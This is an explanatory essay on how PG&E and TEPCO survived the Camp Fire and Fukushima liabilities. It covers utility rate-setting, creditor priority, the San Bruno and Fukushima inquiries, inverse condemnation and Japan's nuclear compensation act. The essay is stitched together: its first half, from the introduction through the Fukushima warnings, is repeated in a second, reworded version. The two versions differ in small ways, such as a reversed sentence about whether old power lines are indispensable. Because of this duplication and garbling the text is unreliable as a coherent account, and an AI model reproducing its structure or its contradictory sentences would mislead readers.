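# Utilities kept alive after causing catastrophes: Pacific Gas and Electric and TEPCO

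## Two monopoly utilities and their disasters

Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) delivers electricity and natural gas to about 16 million people in northern and central California. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) supplies electricity to Tokyo and the surrounding region, and owns the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on the Pacific coast to the north. PG&E's equipment started a series of wildfires between 2015 and 2018, the last of which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down in March 2011 after an earthquake and a tsunami. Both companies then faced claims larger than they could pay, and both still exist. PG&E went through bankruptcy, while the Japanese state took control of TEPCO and kept it out of bankruptcy. Both outcomes depend on how such companies make money and on who takes losses first when they can't pay what they owe.

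### How a regulated utility earns its money

A regulated utility is a company with a local monopoly on delivering power or gas, whose prices a public authority sets or approves. Governments tolerate the monopoly because nearly all the cost of a power line comes from building and maintaining it, and supplying one more household adds almost nothing. Suppose a line down a street costs $100,000 a year and serves 100 houses, or $1,000 per house. If a rival builds a second line and wins half the street, each company has to recover $100,000 from 50 houses, or $2,000 per house. Neither can charge that much because the other can undercut it, and eventually one fails or they merge. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Governments usually let one company build the network, require it to serve everyone in its territory, and control what it charges.

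The argument for monopoly applies to wires and pipes, but it is much weaker for generating and selling electricity, which California and Japan have both opened to some competition. Many Californian towns now buy power for their residents and leave the delivery to PG&E, and Japanese households have been able to choose their supplier since 2016. But only one set of wires reaches each house, so a customer who is appalled by the company that runs the wires cannot switch to another.

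In California the price controller is the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Details differ between countries, but the usual calculation, in Japan as in the United States, runs roughly like this:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the investment that the regulator has approved and the company has not yet written off. The rate of return combines the interest due to lenders with a profit for shareholders. If a $100 million line has a forty-year life and an allowed return of 7.5 percent, customers, known as ratepayers, pay $2.5 million towards the cost of the line and $7.5 million as return in the first year, plus running costs. The regulator permits the return but doesn't guarantee it, and a badly run company can earn less.

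Under this formula, a utility profits from investment but not from upkeep. It earns a return on the cost of replacing a tower, which is added to its rate base, but only recovers the wages of a crew sent to inspect an old one. Regulators commonly fix the allowance for several years ahead, so until the next review, shareholders may keep any inspection money the company doesn't spend. Someone therefore has to check that the work is done. Regulators can use audits, earmarked accounts and fines to counter the incentive to skimp, so the formula alone doesn't prove that any particular company did.

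The regulator can also refuse to let a company recover from ratepayers a cost that its managers incurred imprudently, which leaves shareholders to pay it. Who pays after a disaster can therefore depend on whether the regulator finds that managers acted prudently.

### Who is paid first when a company fails

When a company can't pay everyone it owes, the law sets the order of payment. Secured lenders, who hold a claim on particular assets, are paid first, up to the value of those assets. The costs of the insolvency proceeding come next, along with certain taxes and wages. Ordinary unsecured creditors then share what is left in proportion to what the company owes them. Shareholders get any remainder.

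People whom a bankrupt company has injured or burned out of their homes normally rank as ordinary unsecured creditors. If a company worth 60 owes 30 to secured lenders, 20 to unsecured lenders and 40 to disaster victims, the secured lenders get their full 30. The remaining 30 has to cover claims of 60, so the unsecured lenders get 10, the victims get 20, and the shareholders get nothing. Unlike the victims, the lenders chose to take the risk and charged interest for it.

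Japanese law made this harsher for victims by giving holders of a power company's bonds a claim on all the company's property ahead of ordinary creditors. If the 20 of unsecured lending in the example had been such bonds, the bondholders would have recovered all 20, leaving 10 for victims with claims of 40. An ordinary bankruptcy in Japan could therefore have protected some of the company's financiers at the victims' expense, even though bankruptcy seems the natural way to make financiers bear losses. In a reorganization, where the company keeps operating and its debts are rearranged, creditors may vote to depart from the strict order of repayment.

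### PG&E from San Bruno to Paradise

PG&E's safety problems predate its wildfires. On the evening of September 9, 2010, one of its gas pipelines burst under a street junction in San Bruno, a suburb south of San Francisco. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, reported in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) that the rupture left a crater about 72 feet long and 26 feet wide. The escaping gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes.

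The pipeline was one of three that, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), together carried all the natural gas used in San Francisco and along the Peninsula to its south. It failed at a bad weld in a section PG&E had installed in 1956, after electrical work at a terminal some 39 miles away let the pressure rise that evening. The NTSB faulted PG&E's programme for checking its pipes, which had never found the defect. It also faulted the CPUC and the US Department of Transportation for exempting older pipelines from a pressure test that would probably have exposed the flaw, and the CPUC for failing to detect how inadequate PG&E's checks were. The line had no valves that could shut automatically or by remote control.

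A criminal conviction and very large fines followed, but so did more accidents. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Approving Reorganization Plan* (2020) lists a fatal gas explosion in Rancho Cordova in 2008, before San Bruno; the death of a worker in a botched power-plant demolition in 2012; a gas explosion that destroyed a house in Carmel in 2014; and an injury to a city employee that same year, caused by PG&E's failure to mark an underground cable properly. It calls the company's recent safety performance "dismal to abysmal". PG&E's written testimony left out its safety history. The parent company's chief executive answered "No. It is what it is" when a questioner put it to him that this was not a good history.

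By then the fires outweighed everything else on the list. The commissioners counted two deaths in the 2015 Butte Fire, nine in the 2017 Redwood Fire and six in the 2017 Atlas Fire. State fire investigators traced all three to trees or branches touching PG&E's power lines. Power grids commonly start fires this way, and to prevent them crews have to keep walking the lines and cutting back whatever might fall on them.

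The Camp Fire started on November 8, 2018, at a PG&E transmission tower in the Feather River Canyon. A C-shaped hook on the tower held up a string of insulators, which kept a live cable away from the steel. Decades of rubbing had worn the hook about seven-eighths of the way through. It snapped in a strong wind shortly after six in the morning, and the loose cable swung against the tower. The resulting electric arc melted metal from both, and the drops fell into dry brush. According to the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020), the fire reached the settlement of Concow within an hour and then Paradise, seven miles from its origin. Cal Fire, the state's firefighting agency, identified a second ignition the same day, where vegetation had touched one of PG&E's local distribution lines, and this smaller fire merged with the first.

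PG&E had expected the wind and told about 70,000 customers that it might cut their power, but then decided that conditions did not warrant it. A shutoff would not have cut power to the line the hook supported, because the plan did not cover transmission lines.

The CPUC's safety staff found that climbing the tower could have revealed the worn hook in time to prevent the fire, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. The tower was nearly a century old, and no PG&E crew had climbed it in the 17 years since 2001. The staff also concluded that the inspection failures on this tower were "not isolated" (Claims Journal, 2019), and PG&E told the press that it accepted the staff's conclusions (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The regulator's own inspectors had not looked at that stretch of line for six years. PG&E left the line switched off after the fire, and it was still off a year later, which suggests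 that electricity service may be indispensable even if some of the old lines are not.

The fire burned about 153,000 acres and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings. Most counts put the deaths at 85. The public broadcaster KPBS reported that the county prosecutor charged PG&E with 84 deaths because he could not prove that the utility had caused one of them. The California Public Utilities Commission used 86 in its 2020 decision, citing a brief from its own consumer advocates, and did not explain the difference.

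### The accident at Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. A reactor still gives off a great deal of heat after shutdown, so pumps have to keep water moving over the fuel. The earthquake had cut the plant's connection to the grid, and diesel generators took over. Within an hour, a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high flooded most of the generators, much of the switchgear and many of the batteries.

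Without power, the operators could not cool the reactors reliably and for long periods could not read the instruments. Over the following days the fuel in all three reactors melted. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in three of the reactor buildings, and radioactive material spread over the countryside. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave and later evacuated areas further out. About 150,000 people left their homes. The accident is rated level 7, the highest on the international scale for nuclear accidents.

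Some of this was avoidable even after the wave had struck. The government-appointed Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations interviewed 772 people. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) compares Fukushima Daiichi with its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, a few miles down the coast. Staff at Daini generally checked that a new way of getting water into a reactor worked before they gave up the old one. At Daiichi's reactor 3, the operators shut down one cooling system by hand with no substitute ready, and no water went in for more than six hours. The committee took into account that Daini still had power from outside, which made everything there easier, but it still judged the response at Daiichi inappropriate.

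### What the inquiries found about the warnings

The plant's defences assumed a tsunami of 5.7 metres, later revised to 6.1. TEPCO had reached the figure by a method that relied on historical records and so left out prehistoric tsunamis. In 2008 its own staff produced one new estimate above 15 metres and another, based on a tsunami in the year 869, above 9 metres. The company took no concrete measures in response to either.

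TEPCO had reasons to doubt its tsunami estimates, which the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations set out in its interim findings. To get the 15-metre figure, TEPCO's analysts had taken a model of an earthquake source about 200 kilometres to the north and moved it opposite the plant, so managers regarded the result as hypothetical. The 9-metre figure depended on unfinished research. Both objections have some merit, but the committee answered that records of past tsunamis are few and that a wave well above the design height can disable many safety systems at once. Because the damage could be so severe, TEPCO had reason to prepare even though the estimates were uncertain.

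I find the smaller omissions harder to excuse than the missing sea wall.

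## Two monopoly utilities and their disasters

Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) delivers electricity and natural gas to about 16 million people in northern and central California. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) supplies electricity to Tokyo and the surrounding region, and owns the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on the Pacific coast to the north. PG&E's equipment started a series of wildfires between 2015 and 2018, the last of which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down in March 2011 after an earthquake and a tsunami. Both companies then faced claims larger than they could pay, but both still exist. PG&E went through bankruptcy, while the Japanese state took control of TEPCO and kept it out of bankruptcy. Both outcomes depend on how such companies make their money and on who takes the first losses when they can't pay their debts.

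### How a regulated utility earns its money

A regulated utility is a company with a local monopoly on delivering power or gas, whose prices a public authority sets or approves. Governments tolerate the monopoly because nearly all the cost of a network comes from building and maintaining it, and supplying one more household adds almost nothing. Suppose a power line down a street costs $100,000 a year and serves a hundred houses, or $1,000 per house. If a rival builds a second line and wins half the street, each company has to recover $100,000 from fifty houses, or $2,000 per house. Neither can charge that much without being undercut by the other, so eventually one fails or they merge. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Governments usually respond by letting one company build the network, requiring it to serve everyone in its territory, and controlling what it charges.

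The argument for monopoly applies to wires and pipes, but is much weaker for generating and selling electricity. California and Japan have both opened those businesses to some competition. Many Californian towns now buy power for their residents and leave the delivery to PG&E, and Japan has let households choose their supplier since 2016. But only one set of wires reaches each house, so customers can't switch to another delivery company, however much they despise the one they have.

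In California the price controller is the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Details differ between countries, but the usual calculation, in Japan as in the United States, runs roughly like this:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the investment that the regulator has approved and the company has not yet written off. The rate of return blends the interest due to lenders with a profit for shareholders. For a $100 million line with a forty-year life and an allowed return of 7.5 percent, the ratepayers (the utility's customers) pay $2.5 million towards the cost of the line and $7.5 million as return in the first year, plus whatever it costs to run. The regulator permits the return but doesn't guarantee it, and a badly run company can earn less.

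Under this formula, a utility profits from investment, not upkeep. Replacing a tower adds to its rate base, but if it sends a crew up an old tower, it recovers only the crew's wages. Regulators commonly set the allowance several years ahead, so shareholders may keep money budgeted for inspections but not spent until the next review. This makes oversight necessary. Regulators know this and have tools such as audits and fines, so the formula alone doesn't prove that any particular company skimped.

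The regulator can also refuse to let a company recover from ratepayers a cost that its managers incurred imprudently, in which case shareholders pay it. After a disaster, a finding about how managers behaved can therefore determine whether ratepayers or shareholders pay.

### Who gets paid first when a company fails

When a company can't pay everyone it owes, the law ranks its creditors. Secured lenders, who hold a claim on particular assets, come first, up to the value of those assets. Next come the costs of the insolvency proceeding and certain taxes and wages. Ordinary unsecured creditors then share what is left in proportion to what the company owes them. Shareholders get anything left after that.

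People whom a company has injured or burned out of their homes normally rank as ordinary unsecured creditors, alongside lenders who chose to lend and charged interest for the risk. Suppose a company is worth 60 and owes 30 to secured lenders, 20 to unsecured lenders and 40 to disaster victims. The secured lenders get their full 30. The remaining 30 has to cover claims of 60, so the unsecured lenders get 10, the victims get 20 and the shareholders get nothing.

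Japanese law made this harsher for victims by giving holders of a power company's bonds a claim on all the company's property ahead of ordinary creditors. If the 20 of unsecured lending in the example had been such bonds, the bondholders would have taken all 20, leaving 10 for victims with claims of 40. An ordinary bankruptcy in Japan could therefore have protected some of the company's financiers at the victims' expense, even though bankruptcy seems the natural way to make financiers pay. In a reorganization, where the company keeps operating and rearranges its debts, creditors may also vote to depart from the strict order of repayment.

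### PG&E from San Bruno to Paradise

PG&E had safety troubles before the wildfires. On the evening of September 9, 2010, one of its gas pipelines burst under a street junction in San Bruno, a suburb south of San Francisco. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, reported in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) that the rupture left a crater about 72 feet long and 26 feet wide. The escaping gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes.

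The pipeline was one of three that, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), together carried all the natural gas used in San Francisco and along the Peninsula to its south. It failed at a bad weld in a section that PG&E had installed in 1956, after electrical work at a terminal about 39 miles away let the pressure rise that evening. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) faulted PG&E's programme for checking its pipes, which had never found the defect. It also faulted the CPUC and the US Department of Transportation for exempting older pipelines from a pressure test that would probably have exposed the flaw, and the CPUC for failing to detect how inadequate PG&E's checks were. The NTSB added that the line had no valves that could shut automatically or by remote control.

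A criminal conviction, very large fines, and more accidents followed. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Approving Reorganization Plan* (2020) lists a fatal gas explosion in Rancho Cordova in 2008, before San Bruno; a worker's death in a botched power-plant demolition in 2012; and, in 2014, a gas explosion that destroyed a house in Carmel and an injury to a city employee because PG&E had failed to mark an underground cable properly. It says the company's recent safety performance had "ranged from dismal to abysmal". When a questioner suggested to the parent company's chief executive that this was not a good history, he answered, "No. It is what it is." PG&E's own written testimony had left out its safety history.

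By then, fires had become the most serious problem on the list. The commissioners counted two deaths in the 2015 Butte Fire, nine in the 2017 Redwood Fire and six in the 2017 Atlas Fire. State fire investigators traced all three to trees or branches touching PG&E's power lines. This is a common cause of power-line fires, and to prevent them crews have to keep walking the lines and cutting back whatever might fall on them.

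The Camp Fire began on November 8, 2018, when a worn hook broke on a transmission tower in the Feather River Canyon. The C-shaped hook held up a string of insulators that kept a live cable away from the steel tower. Years of rubbing had worn the hook about seven-eighths of the way through, and it snapped in a strong wind shortly after six in the morning. The loose cable struck the tower, causing an electric arc that melted metal from both, and the molten drops fell into dry brush. The fire reached Concow within an hour and then spread to Paradise, seven miles from its origin, according to the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020). Cal Fire, the state's firefighting agency, identified a second ignition where vegetation had touched one of PG&E's local distribution lines. The larger fire later overran this second one.

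PG&E expected the wind and warned about 70,000 customers that it might cut their power, but then decided that conditions did not warrant it. The cut would not have prevented the fire, because the plan did not cover transmission lines.

The CPUC's safety staff thought that PG&E could have found the worn hook in time by climbing the tower, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The tower was nearly a century old, and no PG&E crew had climbed it since 2001. The staff also concluded that the inspection failures on this tower were "not isolated" (Claims Journal, 2019), and PG&E accepted the staff's conclusions (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The CPUC's own inspectors had not looked at that stretch of line for six years. PG&E switched the line off after the fire and still had it off about a year later, which suggests that some old lines may not be indispensable even if electricity service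 is.

The fire burned about 153,000 acres and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings. Most counts put the deaths at 85. According to the public broadcaster KPBS, the county prosecutor charged PG&E with 84 deaths because he could not prove that the utility had caused one of them. The California Public Utilities Commission used 86 in its 2020 decision, citing a brief from its Public Advocates Office, and did not explain the difference.

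### The accident at Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast. The three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. A reactor still gives off a great deal of heat after it shuts down, so pumps have to keep water moving over the fuel. The earthquake had cut the plant's connection to the grid, and diesel generators took over. Within an hour, a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high hit the site and flooded most of the generators, much of the switchgear and many of the batteries.

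Without power, the operators could not cool the reactors reliably, and for long stretches could not read the instruments. Over the following days, the fuel in all three reactors melted. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in three of the plant's reactor buildings, and radioactive material spread over the countryside. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave and later cleared areas further out. About 150,000 people left their homes. The accident is rated level 7, the highest on the international scale.

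Some of the failures at Fukushima Daiichi came after the tsunami struck. A government-appointed inquiry, which interviewed 772 people, compared the plant with its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, a few miles down the coast (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, 2012). Staff at Daini generally checked that a new way of getting water into a reactor worked before they gave up the old one. At Daiichi's reactor 3, the operators shut down one cooling system by hand with no substitute ready, and no water went in for more than six hours. The committee took into account that Daini still had outside power, which made the work there easier, but it still judged the response at Daiichi inappropriate.

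### What the inquiries found about the warnings

The plant's defences assumed a tsunami of 5.7 metres, later revised to 6.1. TEPCO had calculated the original height from historical records, which left out prehistoric tsunamis. In 2008 the company produced two new estimates, one above 15 metres and another, based on a tsunami in the year 869, above 9 metres. It took no concrete measures in response to either.

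TEPCO had reasons for discounting the tsunami estimates, which the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations set out in its interim findings. Analysts had produced the 15-metre figure by taking a model of a wave source some 200 kilometres to the north and moving it opposite the plant, so TEPCO regarded the result as hypothetical. The 9-metre figure depended on a source model that researchers had not yet finalized. Both objections had some merit, but the committee replied that records of past tsunamis are few and that a wave well above the design height can knock out many safety systems at once. Because the potential damage was so severe, even an uncertain estimate was a reason to prepare.

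The smaller omissions are harder to excuse than the missing sea wall, because TEPCO only had to accept that all the power might fail at once, not expect a 15-metre wave. It had no manual for restoring power or instruments after a total blackout, had not trained its staff for one, and kept no stock of equipment for the purpose. Crews eventually used fire engines to pump water into the reactors, but they lost time because nobody had written a procedure for it. The committee attributed this lack of preparation to a "myth of safety", a belief among operators and government that a severe accident could not happen in Japan.

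The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had done little to challenge that belief. It belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. That ministry's predecessor first took up measures against severe accidents in 1992. It made them voluntary for operators and considered only internal causes such as mechanical faults and human error, not earthquakes or tsunamis.

Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, NAIIC, whose chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". The inquiry described collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. It found that the safety agency had not pressed TEPCO to prepare for a full blackout because the agency thought one improbable, and had instead asked the company to explain why new measures would be unnecessary. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power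 Stations was milder. Its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* attributed the major direct causes to the earthquake and tsunami, and treated poor preparation as part of what made the accident so grave. Despite the difference in tone, both bodies found that the company and its regulator had prepared badly. The parliamentary inquiry also would not rule out that the earthquake had damaged reactor 1 before the tsunami arrived, which mattered because TEPCO's defence rested on the tsunami's extraordinary size.

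PG&E could not point to a natural disaster as rare as the tsunami that struck TEPCO's plant. Drought and wind explain how far the Camp Fire spread, but strong autumn winds are ordinary in that canyon, and the spark came from the company's own worn hook. The fire was also the latest of several in four years, and the company already had the gas explosions on its record. California's authorities therefore had to ask whether PG&E should go on running the same network. TEPCO's plant failed once, in a disaster far outside living memory, and the charge against the company is that it knew enough to have prepared. In Japan, more of the argument was about how to divide the blame between TEPCO and the state that had supervised it.

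## How both companies came to owe more than they could pay

Much of what PG&E and TEPCO owed did not depend on whether they had been careless, though the inquiries investigated that question at length. California and Japan each have a strict liability rule, which makes such a company pay for the damage it causes even if nobody proves it was at fault. California's judges took their rule from the law on government seizure of land and extended it to private utilities. Japan's parliament wrote its rule for nuclear plants in 1961, before the country had a commercial reactor.

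### Inverse condemnation

When a government needs land for a road, it can force the owner to sell. American law calls this condemnation, and the government starts the case. But a government can also damage property it never meant to take, for instance if the new road sends storm water into somebody's cellar. The owner then has to start the case, and lawyers call it inverse condemnation because the roles are reversed.

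The property owner's right to compensation comes from article I, section 19 of the California constitution. The section, which Hafez quotes in *Investor-Owned Utility Liability*, allows private property to be "taken or damaged" for a public use only in return for just compensation. The property owner has to show that the public works were a substantial cause of the damage, but not that they were the only cause or that anyone was negligent. The California Supreme Court set that standard in 1965 in a case against Los Angeles County, as Hon recounts in *Reconsidering strict liability in light of recent California wildfires* (2019). Under this standard, a utility whose power line is a substantial cause of a wildfire can owe compensation for every house that burns, even if drought and wind were also major causes.

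The early inverse condemnation cases over power lines concerned Los Angeles's city-owned utility, according to Advocate's *Inverse condemnation and damage to private property*. Two appeal court decisions against Southern California Edison then extended the doctrine to private companies, and Legal Planet's *$75k and a Dead Bird* (2026) describes both. In the first, *Barham* (1999), Edison's lines had snapped in the wind and started a brush fire. A jury had already found Edison negligent and awarded the Barhams $400,500, but the court held that they could also claim under inverse condemnation. The judges treated Edison like a public agency for this purpose because the state had given it the power to condemn land for its lines, and the lines served the public.

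In the second case, *Pacific Bell* (2012), the rule applied even though nobody claimed that Edison had been negligent. A large bird got past the guards Edison had fitted to a pole and caused a short circuit that wrecked a telephone company's equipment. Edison asked for a test of reasonable conduct, but the court refused. Edison had to pay $74,767.39 because, the court reasoned, a company with a state-granted monopoly over an essential service had taken on a public duty.

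Both decisions also assume that a utility can pass its losses on to the public. The *Barham* court said the doctrine is meant to spread a loss across the community that benefits from the public works, so that one unlucky member doesn't bear it alone. A city can do that through taxes, and a private utility can do it by raising its rates, as Legal Planet's *Wildfire Liability in California* (2025) explains. But the CPUC has to approve the increase and can refuse.

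San Diego Gas & Electric, the utility at the southern end of the state, faced claims of $5.6 billion from property owners, insurers and public bodies after fires in October 2007. It settled for $2.4 billion. Insurance and payments from third parties left it $476 million short, including legal costs, and it asked the CPUC to let it recover $379 million from customers. The commissioners refused in November 2017 because the company had not met their standard of a prudent manager, and they called inverse condemnation "not relevant" to the question. The federal regulator, which controls the rates for interstate transmission, had already let the company recover about $90 million without asking whether it had been prudent.

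These figures come from San Diego Gas & Electric's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2019) to the US Supreme Court. The company argued that California's courts make utilities pay on the assumption that they can pass the cost on to customers, but that the CPUC then stops them from doing so. On this view, the state has only moved the loss from one private party to another, which inverse condemnation is supposed to prevent.

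I think this is a good objection to the courts' reasoning, because the *Pacific Bell* judges had remarked that there was no evidence the CPUC would block recovery, and now there is. The objection is less persuasive as a complaint about who ended up paying. If the commissioners had agreed, customers would have paid for fires that the CPUC thought the company had failed to manage prudently. The two rules can work together, because victims get paid either way, by customers if the utility was careful and by shareholders if it wasn't. The delay makes the combination dangerous for a utility. It has to pay the victims first and may not learn for years whether it will get the money back, and in the meantime it has to persuade lenders to wait.

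Consumer advocates, by contrast, dislike the doctrine because customers do end up paying. Cal Advocates, the CPUC's consumer office, made that case in *Ratepayer Impacts of Strict Liability and Inverse Condemnation* (2023), while insisting that utilities should still be liable for negligence. In a 2026 report ordered by the legislature, the California Earthquake Authority recommended ending inverse condemnation for utility fires, which would take a constitutional amendment. Fire survivors and insurers could still sue, but they would have to prove fault.

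### PG&E's estimate of its fire debts

PG&E announced in its *Form 8-K* (2019), a notice to investors dated January 13, that it would file for bankruptcy, and estimated that its liability for the fires of 2017 and 2018 "could exceed $30 billion". Insurers had received about $17 billion in claims, roughly $10 billion for the 2017 fires and $7 billion for the Camp Fire. The rest of the estimate covered uninsured property, deaths and injuries, firefighting, evacuation and legal costs.

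The total could exceed $30 billion, because PG&E had left out fines, punitive damages and claims that had not yet emerged. It had reason to expect fines. After the San Bruno explosion, the CPUC had imposed penalties of $1.6 billion, nearly three times the $558 million that third-party claims from the explosion had cost PG&E.

To pay what it owed, PG&E had $1.5 billion in cash, Fortune (2019) reported. It also had liability insurance of about $840 million for the year that included the 2017 fires and $1.4 billion for the year that included the Camp Fire, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019).

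PG&E was still solvent on paper when it filed for bankruptcy on January 29. It listed about $51 billion in liabilities and more than $71 billion in assets, and its managers argued that they needed protection because they could not borrow enough to keep operating, as KQED reported in *PG&E Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Protection* (2019). The $20 billion margin is smaller than the estimated fire liabilities, so whether PG&E was actually solvent depends on how much of that estimate the $51 billion already included. The assets were also of little use for paying claims, because a utility's assets are mostly pipes and wires, which it can't sell without giving up the business.

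California's legislature had already passed a law in September 2018 requiring the CPUC to limit how much of the 2017 fire costs it left with PG&E, so that the company could still provide safe service without harm to ratepayers. PG&E could then recover the excess by issuing special bonds. But the law did not authorize such bonds for the 2018 fires, including the Camp Fire. Even for the 2017 fires, PG&E interpreted the CPUC's procedure as requiring it to pay the claims before applying, and it expected approval to take years.

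San Diego Gas & Electric's lawyers seem to have overstated the role of inverse condemnation when they blamed it for PG&E's bankruptcy. The doctrine made property claims easier to win and put pressure on utilities to settle. But it doesn't cover deaths or injuries, and the worn hook would have given the Camp Fire's victims a good chance of proving negligence. Without inverse condemnation, PG&E might have owed less for some of the 2017 fires, and owed it later, but it would probably still have owed far more for Paradise than its insurance covered.

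### Japan's Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage

Fifty years before the accident, Japan had settled who would pay for nuclear damage. The stated purposes of the *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961) are to protect victims and to help the nuclear industry develop.

Section 3 makes the operator of a reactor liable for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault. The Act sets no upper limit on the amount, which is unusual, since many countries cap what a nuclear operator can owe. Under Section 4, nobody else is liable. Victims therefore know whom to claim from, and companies that build or supply reactors know that claims from a meltdown won't ruin them. The operator can recover money from a third party that caused the damage wilfully, but not from a supplier that was careless, unless their contract allows it.

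Sections 6 and 7 require the operator to have money ready before it runs a reactor, up to 120 billion yen for each large plant. Private insurers cover ordinary accidents but not earthquakes or tsunamis, so the government sells operators a separate agreement for those. Before 2011 the fee was 36 million yen a year for each plant, or 0.03 percent of the sum covered. Victims have first claim on this money under sections 9 and 11, but not on the rest of the operator's property.

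If compensation exceeds the 120 billion yen, Section 16 provides that the government "shall" give the operator the aid it needs to pay, but only when the government considers this necessary for the purposes of the Act, and only as far as parliament approves. Nomura, Hokugo and Takenaka, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012), read this as a power rather than a duty, although governments had told parliament that they would use it when needed. Victims could not sue to make the state top up TEPCO's payments.

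Section 3 also exempts the operator from liability if the damage results from an insurrection or from "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". In that case, Section 17 requires the government to take "the necessary measures" to relieve victims and stop the damage from spreading.

### TEPCO's case for the exemption

TEPCO at first argued that the exception could apply. In *Rescuing Victims and Rescuing TEPCO*, Morita (2012) describes the legal dispute and says the clause was usually read to require that the disaster be unforeseeable, whatever its size. TEPCO's supporters argued that nobody could have foreseen this one. Their opponents pointed to the tsunami of 869, which they considered just as large, and to another company's nuclear plant at Onagawa, which was closer to the epicentre and had survived. TEPCO's own 2008 estimates also made it hard to argue that such a wave was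 unforeseeable.

The government applied a much stricter test. When ministers brought the bill to parliament in 1961, they said the clause was for a "super-act of God", something beyond all imagination, and that an ordinary act of God would not be enough. The government of 2011 took this to mean a disaster that humanity had never experienced. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake does not qualify, because Chile had one of magnitude 9.5 in 1960. It is hard to think of a natural disaster that would meet this test and leave anyone able to claim compensation.

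This was the government's view and did not bind the courts. TEPCO could still have raised the exception as a defence, though it would have had to prove that the exception applied. Instead, on May 10, 2011, it asked for state aid under section 16 on the premise that the exception did not apply. Morita suspected that TEPCO gave up the defence to get the aid. The wording of the Act makes this plausible, since section 16 only helps an operator that is liable.

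If the exception had applied, TEPCO would have owed no compensation under section 3. Its shareholders and lenders would still have had to absorb the loss of the plant, but not the compensation claims, which were the largest threat to them. The government would not have owed the 120 billion yen either, because its agreement covers an operator only when the operator is liable. Victims would have had to rely on section 17, which sets no amount and gives them no right to full compensation. Parliament might still have voted them generous relief, entirely at taxpayers' expense, but the Act did not require it to match their losses. By holding TEPCO liable, the government gave victims a legal claim to full compensation, although TEPCO could not pay it.

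### TEPCO's balance sheet in March 2011

On March 31, 2011, TEPCO's net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) were 1.6024 trillion yen, before accounting for any compensation. That October, a government-appointed committee first estimated compensation at 4.5 trillion yen, using general statistics because most claims had not come in. This was about 2.9 trillion yen more than TEPCO's net assets in March.

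Power bonds made things worse for TEPCO's victims because bondholders ranked ahead of them. Japan's parliament had given the bonds this priority so that utilities could borrow cheaply and keep the electricity supply stable. TEPCO had 4.4251 trillion yen of them outstanding, according to *Why wasn't TEPCO bankrupted?* by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. PG&E's unsecured bondholders, who were owed $18 billion, ranked equally with fire victims, as InsuranceNewsNet reported in *PG&E files for bankruptcy over wildfire claims, 'extraordinary financial challenges'*.

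Morita's breakdown of the accounts allows a rough estimate of what a liquidation would have paid. TEPCO's assets had a book value of 14.8 trillion yen. Employees' pensions, at 0.4 trillion, would have been paid first, followed by the bonds, at 4.4 trillion. Other unsecured creditors were owed 8.3 trillion, including 3.4 trillion in bank loans, some of them emergency loans from that same month. Victims' claims of 4.5 trillion would have ranked equally with these debts, bringing the total for the group to 12.8 trillion.

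How much victims would have recovered then depends on the price of the assets. If the assets had sold for half their book value, or 7.4 trillion yen, 4.8 trillion would have gone to pensions and bonds, leaving 2.6 trillion for claims of 12.8 trillion. Victims would have recovered about 20 percent, or 0.9 trillion yen of their 4.5 trillion. The table repeats the calculation for other prices. It leaves out the cost of the proceedings, which would have lowered the payout, and the separate 120 billion yen, which would have raised it slightly.

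| Sale price as a share of book value | Proceeds (trillion yen) | Left after pensions and bonds (trillion yen) | Share of claims victims recover | Paid to victims (trillion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.8 | 10.0 | 78% | 3.5 |
| 75% | 11.1 | 6.3 | 49% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 7.4 | 2.6 | 20% | 0.9 |
| 33% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1% | under 0.1 |

The bonds' priority reduces victims' recovery most when the assets sell for low prices. If bondholders had ranked equally with all other creditors, victims would have recovered 84 percent of their claims instead of 78 percent in a sale at full book value, and 41 percent instead of 20 percent in a sale at half of book value.

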